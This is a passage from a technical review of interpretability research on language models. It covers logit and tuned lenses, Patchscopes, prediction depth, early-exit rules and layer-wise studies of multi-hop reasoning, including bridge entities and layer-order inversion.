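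On the GPT-Neo text, the tuned lens gives sensible predictions at layers where the logit lens gives none. So the information is present before layer 21, which is roughly where the stream takes a form that the output matrix can decode. Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) found in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* that the tuned lens also improves on the logit lens at every layer of Mamba and RWKV, two families of recurrent language models. In Mamba, though, both lenses decode the earliest layers to the input token, because the model uses the same matrix for input and output.

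*One Size Does Not Fit All* (Kaplan, 2026) measured how much the correction matters halfway through Qwen2.5-0.5B, a 24-layer model. It counted a decoded token as acceptable if it was among the most probable tokens that together hold 90 per cent of the full model's probability. Decoding the stream directly gave an acceptable token at most 1.4 per cent of the time. Rotating the stream before decoding raised this to between 5 and 10 per cent, and applying an unrestricted matrix instead raised it to between 61 and 78 per cent, depending on the kind of text.

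A readout with an extra hidden layer did only slightly better than the plain matrix (64.5 per cent against 63.8). Kaplan concludes that the limit is the information available at that depth, not the readout. This may be too strong, because the larger readout overfitted, reaching 95.4 per cent accuracy on its training data. With more data, it might have extracted more information.

A lens's accuracy also depends on how closely the text it was fitted on matches the text it is used on. In the same model, a readout fitted on prose gave acceptable tokens 66.3 per cent of the time on prose but only 16.5 per cent on code, where a readout fitted on code reached 62.2 per cent. A lens trained on the wrong kind of text would therefore make predictions seem to settle later than they do. Further training of the model itself seems to matter less. Belrose and colleagues found that a lens trained on LLaMA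 13B worked nearly as well on Vicuna 13B, a chat model made from LLaMA 13B.

"Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens" also tests whether the lens relies on the same information as the model. It identifies the directions in the residual stream that most influence the lens, then removes them during the model's forward pass. Removing these directions tended to have an unusually large effect on the model's output too. This is better evidence that the model uses the information than decoding alone, though it concerns the directions that matter on average and not the prediction for any one token.

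### Patchscopes

Another way to read an activation is to have the model's own layers decode it. Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues introduced this method, called Patchscopes, in 2024. The researcher runs the model on a source prompt and saves the activation at one position and layer. The researcher then runs the model on a target prompt, replacing the activation at a chosen position and layer with the saved one. The remaining layers process the saved activation as usual, and the model continues the text.

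The target prompt determines what the researcher learns. If it repeats each word, as in "cat → cat; hello → hello; x →", and the saved activation replaces the one at x, the model tends to produce the word that the activation represents. If it lists names with short descriptions and ends in a placeholder, the model may describe the person or place that the activation represents. The researcher can also transform the activation before inserting it. The logit lens is a special case of this method that sends the activation straight to the output matrix, and the tuned lens is another that applies a learned correction first.

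Patchscopes can detect information in a form that later layers can use but no linear readout can find, but those later layers also do computation of their own. Suppose the saved activation represents France and the target prompt asks for a capital. If the model answers "Paris", the activation contained enough to identify France, but the remaining layers of the second run may have computed Paris. A researcher can even insert an activation from layer 20 into layer 1, so that it passes through far more layers than it had left in the original run. The earliest layer at which Patchscopes succeeds shows when the activation contains enough information for the model to produce the answer, though computing the answer may still take many steps.

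### Prediction depth

Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur (2021), in *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty*, introduced prediction depth to measure how hard an image is for a trained classifier. They stored the activations of all the training images at several points in the network, from the raw input to the final output. For any given image, they found the 30 training images with the most similar activations at each point and took a vote on the class. If c(ℓ) is the winner at point ℓ and c is the network's final answer, the prediction depth is

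the smallest ℓ for which c(m) = c at every m ≥ ℓ.

An image has a prediction depth of zero if the vote matches the network's final answer, right or wrong, on the raw pixels and at every later point. The match has to last because, with ten classes, a single vote will often match by luck.

Prediction depth was low for typical examples of a class and high for confusing or mislabelled images, which matches intuition about which images are hard. Average depth was lowest for Fashion-MNIST (clothing), followed by SVHN (house numbers), CIFAR-10 (photographs in 10 classes) and CIFAR-100 (photographs in 100 classes). Predictions that settled in early layers were more often correct, and the network had usually learned them earlier in training.

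Baldock and colleagues also report that prediction depth is highly consistent across different random starting weights and across three architectures. The two convolutional networks, ResNet18 and VGG16, agreed with each other more than VGG16 agreed with the third, a plain MLP. This suggests that prediction depth reflects something about the image rather than an accident of one training run.

This consistency doesn't show that the measure tracks computation, though. All the networks shared the same decoder, and an image that looks unlike others of its class will tend to have neighbours from other classes in the early layers of any network. A different decoder might identify the class at an earlier layer.

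In language models, researchers replace the vote with a lens and the class with the next token. Some use a looser definition, the first layer at which the model's final prediction ranks first, whether or not it stays there.

### Early predictions that later layers overturn

Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, applied tuned lenses to four language models as they continued Wikipedia passages. At the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, more than 75 per cent of the top predictions were among the ten most frequent tokens in English Wikipedia, compared with about 33 per cent of the final predictions. The final prediction differed from the layer 1 prediction almost 80 per cent of the time when the layer 1 prediction was one of these very frequent tokens, and nearly every time when it was outside the thousand most frequent.

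Gupta and colleagues describe the model as making statistical guesses and then refining them, but the lens may be producing those guesses. If the stream at layer 1 held no useful information about the next token, the lens would minimise its loss by outputting the average of the model's final distributions, in which the most common tokens rank highest.

They tested for bias in the lens by training new lenses in which the most frequent token had a thousand times less influence on training. That token was still very often the top prediction, so a simple training artefact is unlikely to explain the result. But the result doesn't show that the model itself represents a prediction, because it also fits the weaker claim that the lens can extract little information about the next token from early layers.

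In both Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3 8B, which have 32 layers each, determiners such as "the" first become the top prediction at around layer 5, on average. Nouns, verbs and adjectives get there closer to layer 20. Gupta and colleagues take this as evidence that easier tokens need fewer layers. But if "the" is the top prediction at almost every position in the first layers, it will also be the top prediction where it happens to be correct. A default guess that turns out to be right can therefore make it look as if the model needed few layers to predict the token.

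Requiring the prediction to stay the same does not remove this problem. If a lens decodes "the" from layer 1 onwards and the model outputs "the", the prediction depth is 1, even if layers 2 to 20 did a lot of computation that could have led to a noun instead. Gupta and colleagues found a similar order of word types when they recorded the last layer at which the token reached the top rank, but this check has the same weakness. To find out whether the output depended on the later layers, one would have to intervene on them.

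### Rules for stopping early

Prediction depth can only be measured after all the layers have run, because a later layer could still change the prediction. An early-exit system has to decide whether to stop at an intermediate layer, without knowing what the later layers would predict.

The most common early-exit rule uses confidence. The system decodes a distribution p(ℓ) at layer ℓ with a lens or a trained classifier, and stops if the probability of the top token exceeds a threshold τ. DeeBERT, an early-exit method for text classifiers, instead uses entropy, which measures how spread out the distribution is. PABEE stops once several layers in a row make the same prediction.

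Other exit rules use the activations without decoding them. In *ADEPT* (Yoo, Malla and colleagues, 2026), a token stops when its current activation points in nearly the same direction as the sum of its activations at all earlier layers. A trained module then estimates the final activation. For GPT-2 XL, this module has 184 million parameters, nearly as many as six of the model's 48 layers, so an exit at layer 20 takes more computation than the 20 layers alone.

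*TIDE* (Jaber and Jaber, 2026) trains a router, a small network that decides where a token exits. It compares each token's activation h at every fourth layer with the token's final activation, and labels the token as converged at that layer if their cosine similarity exceeds 0.98. The router learns to predict these labels from h alone, so it doesn't need the final activation when the model is in use.

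The right token can't always be decoded from an activation that has stopped changing. Kaplan compared the streams at adjacent layers and found almost no relation between their similarity and whether the decoded token was acceptable, with rank correlations between −0.12 and 0.11. Yoo and colleagues found that comparing a layer only with the adjacent one works worse than comparing it with all earlier layers, because a token may stabilise briefly and then change again.

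Looped models can learn when to stop. The idea goes back to Alex Graves's Adaptive Computation Time (2016), in which a network learns a probability of halting at each step. In many current versions, a small exit head scores the activation after each loop, and the model stops looping on a token once its score passes a threshold. Other versions use a stopping rule that needs no training and stop when the activation or the decoded prediction barely changes between two loops.

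As Mishra and colleagues reported, Ouro still runs the remaining loops after a token exits, in case later tokens need the results. In *Depth-Adaptive Inference of Looped Language Models via Continuous Depth Batching*, Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026) skip these loops and copy the token's last stored state into them instead.

### Where tokens exit

Kaplan measured early exits in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a 28-layer model with a single exit at layer 14, using seven kinds of prompt, with sixty of each. He compared one safe threshold for all prompts with a separate safe threshold for each kind. A threshold was safe if at least 90 per cent of the tokens that exited early were acceptable under the full model.

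| Kind of prompt | Exits with shared threshold of 0.98 | Separate threshold | Exits with separate threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic word problems | 50.4% | 0.30 | 96.4% |
| Extracting facts from a passage | 30.0% | 0.62 | 66.9% |
| Customer-service replies | 21.8% | 0.70 | 56.8% |
| Completing Python functions | 18.2% | 0.93 | 29.3% |
| Explanations in English | 9.1% | 0.89 | 21.8% |
| The same, with a fixed format | 8.4% | 0.91 | 19.2% |
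| Explanations in Chinese | 7.6% | 0.98 | 7.6% |

Both columns of exit rates come from the same network and prompts, yet the share of arithmetic tokens that exit nearly doubles from one to the other. We therefore can't infer from an exit rate how much depth the tokens needed unless we also know the threshold. The seven kinds of token rank in the same order in both columns, so the ranking is less sensitive to the threshold than the rates are.

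Even the ranking may have little to do with computation. A confidence rule triggers an exit when one token is far more probable than the rest. Explanatory prose often allows several good next words, so confidence can stay low through the last layer even if the distribution settled much earlier. Arithmetic answers contain a lot of formulaic wording, which is easy to predict.

The English and Chinese prompts cover the same sixty topics. With the shared threshold, their exit rates differ by 1.5 percentage points. With separate thresholds, the gap grows to 14 points, because confident early predictions are wrong more often in Chinese, so Chinese needs a higher threshold. Kaplan suggests that multilingual models may form language-specific output late, which would mean that the content is ready before the Chinese word. He didn't test this, and no native speaker reviewed the translated prompts.

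The layer at which a token exits also depends on the exit rule. Yoo and colleagues compared three rules on GPT-2 XL, using the same text and model weights throughout. With DeeBERT and PABEE, most tokens exited in the last quarter of the layers, while with ADEPT the exits were spread more widely. Lowering ADEPT's threshold spread them wider still.

The early exits that Jaber and Jaber report are less informative than they look. They say that all 322 tokens from 16 prompts exited a 32-layer DeepSeek model early, 16 at layer 11 and 306 at layer 31. They describe layer 31 as the second-to-last checkpoint, but their algorithm appears to number layers from 0, which would make it the model's final layer. If so, 95 per cent of the tokens skipped no layers. The other 16 might be one special token from each prompt, such as the first. Qwen3 8B also had 16 exits before its last checkpoint at the lower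 of two thresholds, and none at the higher one. In any case, the system runs every layer before choosing which one to decode.

Schwethelm and colleagues studied Ouro 1.4B, which can run its 24 layers up to four times. At the exit threshold they selected, the model generated text 1.32 to 1.53 times as fast as with all four loops. A speed-up of 1.53 implies that it ran at most about 2.6 loops per token on average. The researchers note that lower thresholds can reduce accuracy.

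### An exit is not the minimum depth

If a token exits at layer 14 with the same prediction the full model would have made, then 14 layers and the readout were enough for that token. This gives an upper limit on the depth it needed, since an earlier exit might also have worked. If a token doesn't exit early, we learn very little, because its prediction may have settled many layers before the end without meeting the exit rule.

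A token can also exit too early. Kaplan gave three models sixty new arithmetic problems, and each solved all sixty when it ran every layer. When tokens could exit at half depth with a threshold of 0.7, 55 to 78 per cent of them did, and the models solved 10, 12 and 28 problems. With a threshold of 0.85, they solved 11, 34 and 40.

The standard measure of quality didn't reveal this loss. The model that solved 12 problems had its highest rate of acceptable tokens on arithmetic, at 87.4 per cent. Its answers ran to about 200 tokens, of which perhaps five carried the result, so the average exit rate mainly reflects the words around the numbers. A wrong digit can also count as acceptable, because many digits may be plausible under the full model at that point.

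The lost answers don't prove that the digits needed more than half the layers. An early mistake becomes part of the text the model reads next, and the system only estimates the activations that skipped layers would have produced. Either problem could spoil a later digit even if that digit came from the full network. In a smaller model, the text degenerated after about eight tokens when every token exited at half depth. To find the depth a particular digit needs, a researcher would have to vary the exit for that digit alone and keep the rest of the text and the stored activations intact.

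### Early concepts and late answers

Even a perfect measure of when an output settles would not show when the concepts behind it formed. Gupta and colleagues studied factual questions whose answers have three tokens, such as "New York City". In Pythia-6.9B, the first token reaches the top rank at around layer 27, the second at around layer 20 and the third at around layer 12. They attribute this to the first token being the hardest to choose. When the model produces "City", "New York" is already in its input. But the whole answer is one fact, so none of these layers can be the single layer at which the model retrieves it.

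On multiple-choice questions, the tokens for the permitted answers, such as A, B, C and D, rise to the top ranks in the first half of the network, and the model chooses among them later. When the model labels a text as positive or negative, "positive" stays ahead of "negative" on average until the last layer, whichever label the model gives.

Gupta and colleagues confirmed the first stage with patching. They took the activation at the answer position from a sentiment-classification task and inserted it at the same layer while the model was answering a multiple-choice question. Patching early layers left the model answering with a letter, while patching later layers made it answer "positive" or "negative". The change came at about the layer where the tuned lens first ranked all the permitted answers at the top. So the model represents the kind of answer required well before it selects one,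 and prediction depth measures only when it selects the answer.

Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026), in *The Signs Were Always There*, tried to measure the gap directly in eight models, including some that aren't transformers. They kept only the sign, plus or minus, of each number in an activation. In one experiment, they corrupted the subject of a question, which lowered the probability of the right answer, and then restored the original signs at the subject's position in a single layer. In layers within the first 15 per cent of the network's depth, this recovered a median of 94 to 100 per cent of the lost probability, depending on the model, whereas random signs lowered the probability further.

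They also tried to read the answer itself by comparing the signs of the current activation with those of each candidate answer. At the best layers, which lay between 74 and 89 per cent depth, this picked the right candidate 68 to 80 per cent of the time. For a prompt about the capital of France, the closest matches at 12 per cent depth were words such as "capital", "city" and "currency". London, Madrid and Paris appeared by 38 per cent, but Paris did not lead clearly until around 75 per cent.

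The early result is weaker evidence than it seems, because all the later layers still run after the restoration and can compute the answer from the subject as usual. Restoring the entire input vector before any layer had run would, by definition, recover all the lost probability. The experiment shows that the signs preserve the subject's identity in early layers. Nalagatla and colleagues also detected nearly all of their 175 test concepts from the models' input vectors alone, so many of these concepts are present before the first layer runs.

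The late result is also limited because its reference patterns come from words that the model read on their own. The model's activation when it is about to produce "Paris" may differ from its activation when it has just read "Paris", so the answer could be present before the comparison detects it. The two experiments also use different positions, the subject in one and the end of the prompt in the other, so part of the gap is the time attention takes to move information between them.

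## Does a concept that appears at a later layer take more dependent steps?

A concept that appears at a later layer does not necessarily take more dependent steps. It may have taken as few layers to form as a concept that a simple decoder can read early. Multi-hop questions, which join several facts, are a good test because the number of facts suggests how many steps an answer might take. In small networks trained on artificial facts, the lookups follow the order of the layers. In large pretrained models, the order is less regular, and some answers seem to become readable before the facts they depend on.

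### What an onset layer can bound

Suppose a linear probe reads a concept from the residual stream after layer 4. Only four layers have run by then, at any token position, so no chain of steps behind the concept passes through more than four layers. More generally, if a decoder succeeds after layer L and does the equivalent of d further layers of computation itself, then

serial depth ≤ L + d,

with depth counted in layers. For a linear probe d is close to zero, so the onset layer is itself an upper bound. The bound only applies to inputs on which the probe is right, and only if the probe reads the concept and not a surface cue.

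A late onset doesn't set a minimum number of dependent steps. The concept may have formed early at another token position and stayed there until attention copied it to the position under study. It may have formed early in a form that a linear probe can't detect. Or, as in the invented example of the key, most of the layers before the onset may have contributed nothing to it. If one concept has its onset at layer 4 and another at layer 9, the first took at most four layers and the second at most nine, but the second could still have taken fewer steps than the first.

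To show that a concept took at least a certain number of steps, a researcher has to find the intermediate results and intervene on each one to show that the next depends on it.

### Hops and bridge entities

A *hop* is one lookup, in which a relation leads from one entity to another. Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, use the example "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". The first hop leads from the song to John Lennon, and the second leads from Lennon to Yoko Ono. Lennon is the *bridge entity*, which the question never names. A question with k hops follows the chain

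e₁ = r₁(e₀), e₂ = r₂(e₁), …, eₖ = rₖ(eₖ₋₁),

where e₀ is the subject, eₖ is the answer and the k − 1 entities between them are bridges.

A network may need fewer steps than the question has hops. It could store the link from "Imagine" to Yoko Ono as a single fact. It could also combine relations. On a four-hop question, it might look up e₁ and combine the third and fourth relations in the first step, look up e₂ in the second, and apply the combined relation to e₂ in the third.

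### Networks that work hop by hop

The clearest evidence that layers correspond to hops comes from Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*. They invented 500 people in five tiers of 100 and linked each person to people in the next tier by 20 relations, such as "instructor". They then trained a 12-layer network from scratch on all the single facts and on some of the questions that combine them. When the training data included two million four-hop questions, the network answered new four-hop questions perfectly.

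Linear probes consistently found all four entities of the chain only at the last token of the question. To see whether the network used them, Yao and colleagues paired questions that differed in only one entity. For the first hop, the second question had a different e₁ but the same e₂, e₃ and e₄. They copied the last token's activation from the second question's run into the first's, one layer at a time. If the network hasn't looked up e₂ by that layer, it will apply the next relation to the wrong person and probably give a wrong answer. If it has, the copied activation contains the same e₂ and the answer stays the same.

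Changing the first entity, e₁, had its strongest effect at layer 1 and little effect in later layers. Changing the second, e₂, mattered mainly at layers 2 and 3, and changing the third and fourth mattered in even later layers. Because the answer depended on each entity in turn, this is evidence of a minimum number of steps, which the probes alone could not provide.

Yao and colleagues also trained shallower networks on a smaller set of 250 people and 10 relations, with enough questions for a 12-layer network to succeed:

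| Hops | 2 layers | 3 layers | 4 layers | 5 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31% | 96% | 97% | 100% |
| 3 | 13% | 55% | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 25% | 38% | 83% | 95% |

A network needs about one more layer for each extra hop to exceed 90 per cent accuracy. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of depth, because networks with fewer layers also have fewer parameters. A two-layer network answers a quarter of the four-hop questions correctly, compared with about 2 per cent by guessing, so some answers don't need a layer for every hop.

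They offer a theoretical reason for the growth in depth as well. For a transformer with L layers, H heads, d dimensions and p bits of precision, they prove that some set of relations requires

L ≥ k / (8pdH).

The proof compares how much information about the relations can reach the final tokens with the number of different mappings that k relations can produce, which grows exponentially with k. It assumes that the attention pattern doesn't depend on the subject. With 16-bit numbers and the 768 dimensions and 12 heads of Yao and colleagues' network, the theorem's lower bound on the number of layers is k divided by about 1.2 million. The theorem therefore allows a single layer to answer a four-hop question. The support for one layer per hop comes from the experiments. Yao and colleagues also note that some relations may have shortcuts with few layers.

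In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied an 8-layer network of the same width, trained on 40,000 artificial facts and about 274,000 two-hop questions. The input is the subject followed by the two relations. Using the logit lens, they found that the bridge entity is highly probable at the first relation's position by layer 5, and that the answer's probability starts to rise at the second relation's position after that layer.

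They then replaced the layer 5 activation at the first relation with one from a single fact about a different subject that leads to the same bridge entity. At the second relation, they inserted an activation from a question with a different answer, so that the right answer couldn't already be stored there. Late in training, the network usually still gave the right answer, but accuracy collapsed when they replaced the bridge activation with noise. So the second hop uses a representation of the bridge entity that works whichever subject it came from.

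The two networks do the same kind of lookup at very different depths. One has used its first bridge entity by about layer 2, while the other completes its first lookup around layer 5. Counting each layer as a step would therefore give the second network several times as many steps for one hop.

Zhang and colleagues also show that a network can form a readable bridge entity and still fail to answer the question. They trained the network on some facts individually but left those facts out of the two-hop training questions. When one of these facts was the second hop, accuracy stayed near chance, even though the lower layers had formed the bridge entity correctly. The upper layers had learned to output an entity that was already resolved, and they couldn't use the fact for a new lookup. When they made the upper four layers share weights with the lower four, accuracy rose to 97 per cent if only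 the second hop was one of these facts and 84 per cent if both hops were.

### Two hops in pretrained models

Networks trained on ordinary text are not comparably trained to answer long chains at once. In the experiment by Yao and colleagues, learning to answer four-hop questions took a hundred times as much training data as learning to answer two-hop questions, so a pretrained model may never form an orderly mechanism for four hops.

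Biran and colleagues found a similar order for two-hop questions in six models from the LLaMA and Pythia families. They used Patchscopes, which decodes an activation with a second run of the model. In all six models, the bridge entity first becomes readable at an earlier layer, on average, than the answer. In LLaMA 3 8B, on questions that the model answers correctly, the average is layer 8.9 for the bridge entity, read at the subject's last token, and layer 13.5 for the answer, read at the question's last token.

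The order in which the entities appear depends on the token position. At the last token, LLaMA 3 8B's bridge entity first becomes readable at layer 14.3 on average, more than five layers later than at the subject and slightly after the answer. The bridge also appears after the answer at the last token in LLaMA 2 13B and LLaMA 3 70B. A researcher who looked only at that token would conclude that these models find the answer, Yoko Ono, before the bridge, John Lennon. However, each average includes only the questions on which the method found that entity, so the averages cover different questions. For LLaMA 3 8B, the method found the bridge on 46 per cent of questions at the subject and 37 per cent at the last token, and it found the answer on 74 per cent.

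Biran and colleagues suggest that models fail when the first hop finishes too late, because the remaining layers may lack the fact needed for the second hop. In LLaMA 3 8B, the bridge entity appears at layer 8.9 when the model answers correctly and at layer 11.9 when it answers wrongly even though it encodes both facts. But the delay is only 0.2 layers in LLaMA 2 7B, and in LLaMA 2 13B and Pythia 6.9B, the bridge entity appears slightly earlier when the model fails.

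Their stronger evidence comes from an intervention they call back-patching. They took an activation from a later layer, inserted it at the same position in an earlier layer, and let the model continue, so that it could use the earlier layers again. This corrected 32 to 66 per cent of the failures, depending on the model and position. They counted a failure as corrected if any pair of layers worked, so some of the successes may be due to trying many pairs. Still, the result fits the idea that the later layers lacked a fact that the earlier ones could supply, as in the network that Zhang and colleagues trained.

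### Answers that are readable before their bridges

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, extended the test to longer chains and found cases that don't fit a hop-by-hop order. They used MQuAKE, a set of questions with up to four hops, and two models, GPT-J-6B and Llama 3-8B. They kept the questions for which a model answered both the full question and every single hop correctly, then recorded the average layer at which Patchscopes first produced each entity:

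| Model and hops | Questions | First bridge, at the subject | Answer, at the last token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, 2 hops | 233 | 4.35 | 8.38 |
| GPT-J, 3 hops | 133 | 3.60 | 5.05 |
| GPT-J, 4 hops | 42 | 5.37 | 9.47 |
| Llama 3, 2 hops | 609 | 4.61 | 10.11 |
| Llama 3, 3 hops | 330 | 4.08 | 4.64 |
| Llama 3, 4 hops | 275 | 5.61 | 4.24 |

On four-hop questions in Llama 3, the answer becomes readable on average more than a layer before the first bridge entity. Liu and colleagues call this *layer-order inversion* and argue that it rules out a strict sequence in which each bridge must form before the next entity. They report no inversion on two-hop questions. By these averages, the answer comes before the first bridge only on Llama 3's four-hop questions.

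The size of the gap depends on how they filter out noise. Activations from early layers can make Patchscopes produce arbitrary text, which may happen to include a common country or city from the chain. As a check, they discarded the 90 per cent of outputs least similar to the question. When they ranked outputs over the whole dataset, the answer appeared at layer 5.76 and the first bridge at 5.93. When they ranked them within each question, the layers were 5.10 and 5.88. The answer appeared before the first bridge both times, but the gap was 0.17 layers with the first ranking and 0.78 with the second.

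Another result suggests caution about the averages. In the filtered data for the same questions, the second bridge entity appears at the subject token at layer 3.33 or 2.54 on average, depending on the filter, before both the first bridge and the answer. Either the model finds the second bridge without the first, or the averages are too noisy to give an order. As in the two-hop study, each average includes only the questions on which the method found that entity.

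Comparing entities within the same question avoids this problem. For Llama 3, Liu and colleagues examined questions where both the answer and the first bridge entity were readable. The answer became readable strictly before the bridge in 37.2 per cent of 258 two-hop questions, 46.0 per cent of 185 three-hop questions and 69.8 per cent of 116 four-hop questions. The 95 per cent confidence intervals for two hops (31.5 to 43.3) and four hops (61.0 to 77.4) don't overlap, so the increase is unlikely to be chance. Inversion is absent from two-hop questions on average, but it still occurs in more than a third of them.

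It's hard to say how much of the 37.2 per cent is noise. The first readable layer is the earliest layer at which any of many attempts succeeds, so one chance match in an early layer is enough to lower it. If the answers to long chains are common names more often than the first bridges are, chance matches would produce more inversions in longer chains. One could estimate how often chance matches occur by searching for each answer in the outputs for unrelated questions.

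Liu and colleagues explain inversion with a *recall-and-extract* account. Shallow MLP layers recall many entities that are loosely associated with the text so far, including entities from late in the chain. Deeper attention layers then extract the one that answers the question. The probability of the answer is roughly a sum over routes:

P(eₖ) ≈ P(hop route) × Π P(eᵢ | eᵢ₋₁, rᵢ) + P(direct route) × P(eₖ | direct route) + other routes.

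The product has one factor per hop. If each lookup succeeds with probability 0.8, two hops succeed with probability 0.64 and four with probability 0.41, so a direct route could matter more in longer chains. Liu and colleagues use the formula to motivate their interventions but don't estimate its terms.

Those interventions added noise to the subject's input vector and copied single activations from the noisy run into a normal one. In GPT-J, replacing early activations at the last few tokens lowered the answer's probability more than replacing those at the subject, and the effect grew with the number of hops. In Llama 3, the effect was much weaker at the last tokens than at the subject. This does not fit the account well, because Llama 3 is the model in which the answer appears, on average, before the first bridge. Its early answer may be readable but have little influence on the output.

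Even if the model does have the answers at early layers, this doesn't show that it skipped any steps. A network that does one lookup per layer could complete four hops by layer 4. Inversion casts doubt on the order of the steps, but only if the method would have detected the bridge entities as soon as they formed.

### Why an early Patchscopes reading is not a bound

With Patchscopes, reading a concept from an early layer is also weaker evidence that computing it takes few layers. In the bound L + d, d now counts every layer that runs after the inserted activation. Suppose a researcher takes an activation after layer 4 of Llama 3-8B, which has 32 layers, and inserts it after layer 1 of the second run. The activation then passes through 31 more layers, so the bound is 4 + 31 = 35 layers, more than the model has. Inserting the activation near the end would give a useful bound, but decoding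 early-layer activations this way often fails, for the same reasons that the logit lens fails on them.

In the multi-hop studies, an activation that contained only the title "Imagine" might lead the second run to describe a song by John Lennon. Unless the scoring ignores such mentions, the bridge entity, Lennon, would seem to have formed in the first run even though the second run supplied it.

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested how much such readings of activations reflect the activation itself and how much the model that decodes it. They asked for facts such as a country's currency. With Llama 3.1 8B, Patchscopes gave the right answer 38 per cent of the time on average. The same model was right 64 per cent of the time when given only the original text and the question, without the activation. So a method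 can succeed on this test even if the run that produced the activation never looked up the fact.

They also trained a separate model to reconstruct the input text from one activation, then had Llama answer from the reconstruction. This did at least as well as Patchscopes on about half of the six kinds of fact, so the activations must retain enough of the wording for a second run to repeat the lookup from the start. In another experiment, the decoding model had learned facts that the first model hadn't, and it often used them in its answers. In the multi-hop studies, the same model produces and decodes the activation, so the facts are the model's own, but they may be stored in layers after the one the activation was taken from.

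A linear probe for the answer, trained on the same questions and tested on entities it hasn't seen in the same role, would give a firmer bound. If it succeeded at layer 4, the answer would have taken at most four layers to compute, but we still wouldn't know when the answer formed if the probe failed.

### Answers without composition

A model can answer a multi-hop question without doing the hops if it has learned a link between the subject and the answer. Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model could answer correctly because "United States" often occurs near her name. They call this link a subject–object shortcut. In a relation–object shortcut, the model guesses a common answer from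 the wording of the relation, such as "the country of", regardless of the subject.

To exclude the first kind, they removed every question whose subject and answer appear together in any of 4.8 billion documents, used as a stand-in for the models' unknown training data. About 7,200 of roughly 100,000 questions remained. To exclude the second kind, they asked each question again without its subject and dropped it if the model still answered correctly. They measured how often a model that knew both facts could combine them without writing out the intermediate step. Averaged over models, this rate was about a third of the rate on a similar set of questions without these precautions.

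The rate also depended heavily on the type of bridge entity. The best models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, combined the facts more than 80 per cent of the time when the bridge was a country, but only about 6 per cent of the time when it was a year. Every question has two hops, so the number of hops can't explain the difference. In Mistral 7B, Patchscopes also found the bridge entity more often when it was a country. This fits the view that models succeed when they form a representation of the bridge entity, though Patchscopes could also be finding countries more often partly because they are easier to detect.

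Some composition remains under the strictest check. Yang and colleagues could confirm that certain subjects and answers had never appeared in the same training sequence for OLMo 7B, because its training data is public. Of 110 questions for which the model knew both facts at some point in training, it answered 13 correctly at some point. For 12 of those 13, it had learned the two single facts first.

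The multi-hop studies of layers take weaker precautions against shortcuts. Biran and colleagues removed questions that a model could still answer when the prompt omitted the subject or the first relation, as in "The spouse of Imagine is". This filter doesn't remove questions for which the model has memorised the answer to the complete question. Liu and colleagues required correct answers to all the single hops, but a model that meets this requirement may still have a shortcut from the start of the chain to the final answer. The answer could then appear early, and the bridge could form later without contributing to it.

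In *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) looked for such direct answers with the logit lens, which adds almost no computation of its own. They gave Llama 3 (3B) tasks of the form g(f(x)) and kept the cases where it got each step and the whole task right. When the model gave the Spanish word for an English word's opposite, the English opposite ranked high in the middle layers, but when it gave the birth year of a film's director, the director never became readable.

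Each example's score was the best rank that an intermediate result reached at any layer, on a scale where 1 means top. In 82 per cent of examples the score was either below 0.1 or at least 0.5, so the intermediate result usually either ranked high at some layer or ranked low at every layer. Adding 10 and doubling left different traces from adding 100 and doubling, even though the two tasks have the same form.

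The intermediate result was weakest in tasks where adding one fixed vector to the input's embedding approximates the output's vector well. This property accounted for about 65 per cent of the variation between tasks in the strength of the intermediate result, which was only weakly related to accuracy. Khandelwal and Pavlick conclude that the model maps some inputs to outputs directly. The logit lens might also have missed intermediate results that were present, but they found similar patterns with Patchscopes and report that interventions support their conclusion.

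### Interventions that separate the explanations

The best test of composition is to change only the bridge entity. In the "Imagine" question, a researcher could replace the part of the subject token's activation that encodes John Lennon with the corresponding part for another singer. If the model composes the two facts, its answer should change to that singer's spouse. This change would show at least two dependent steps, because the second lookup must have used the altered result of the first. If the model links the song directly to Yoko Ono, its answer should stay the same. However, an unchanged answer would be weaker evidence, because the model may hold another copy of the bridge entity elsewhere.

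Zhang and colleagues instead kept the bridge and changed the subject. In a pretrained model, the researcher could insert the activation of another Lennon song. The answer should stay the same if the second hop depends only on Lennon. But the model may also link that song directly to Yoko Ono, so this test also needs subjects and answers that don't occur together in training text.

One can test whether the model uses an early answer by removing it at the last token, for example by subtracting the direction that a probe uses to read it at layer 4. If the answer returns in later layers with the same final probability, the model had another way to reach it. If the probability falls, the model was using the early answer or something close to it in the activation. The noise interventions by Liu and colleagues are less specific, because noise in the subject's input changes everything the last token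 receives from the subject, including information needed for later hops.

Blocking attention can show when the information moves. Biran and colleagues stopped the last token from attending to the subject token in windows of seven layers. They report signs of information passing between the two in 78 to 97 per cent of correctly answered questions, but they counted a question if any one of three methods gave a sign. Blocking also stops both "Imagine" and John Lennon from reaching the last token, so losing the answer doesn't by itself show which one the model needed there. The layers at which blocking removes the answer could show this. If the model composes the facts at the last token, blocking attention only in layers before the bridge (John Lennon) forms should do little harm, while blocking it afterwards should remove the answer. If the model links the song's title directly to the answer,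 the answer could survive the later block as long as the title had already reached the last token.

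## How many serial steps does one layer add?

Counting depth in layers treats each layer as one step, although a layer contains dozens of operations that must run one after another. By the finest count in use, a layer of a small language model adds at most about 170 steps. A given representation may need only a few of those steps, or none. Experiments on large pretrained models suggest that many of their layers, especially in the second half, make small adjustments and make little use of one another's results.

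### From layers to two-input gates

Brown-Cohen and colleagues find an upper bound on opaque serial depth by rewriting a network as a circuit of simple gates. Each gate either combines two numbers, for example by adding or multiplying them, or applies a function such as a square root to one number. A gate counts as one step, and gates that don't depend on each other run at the same time.

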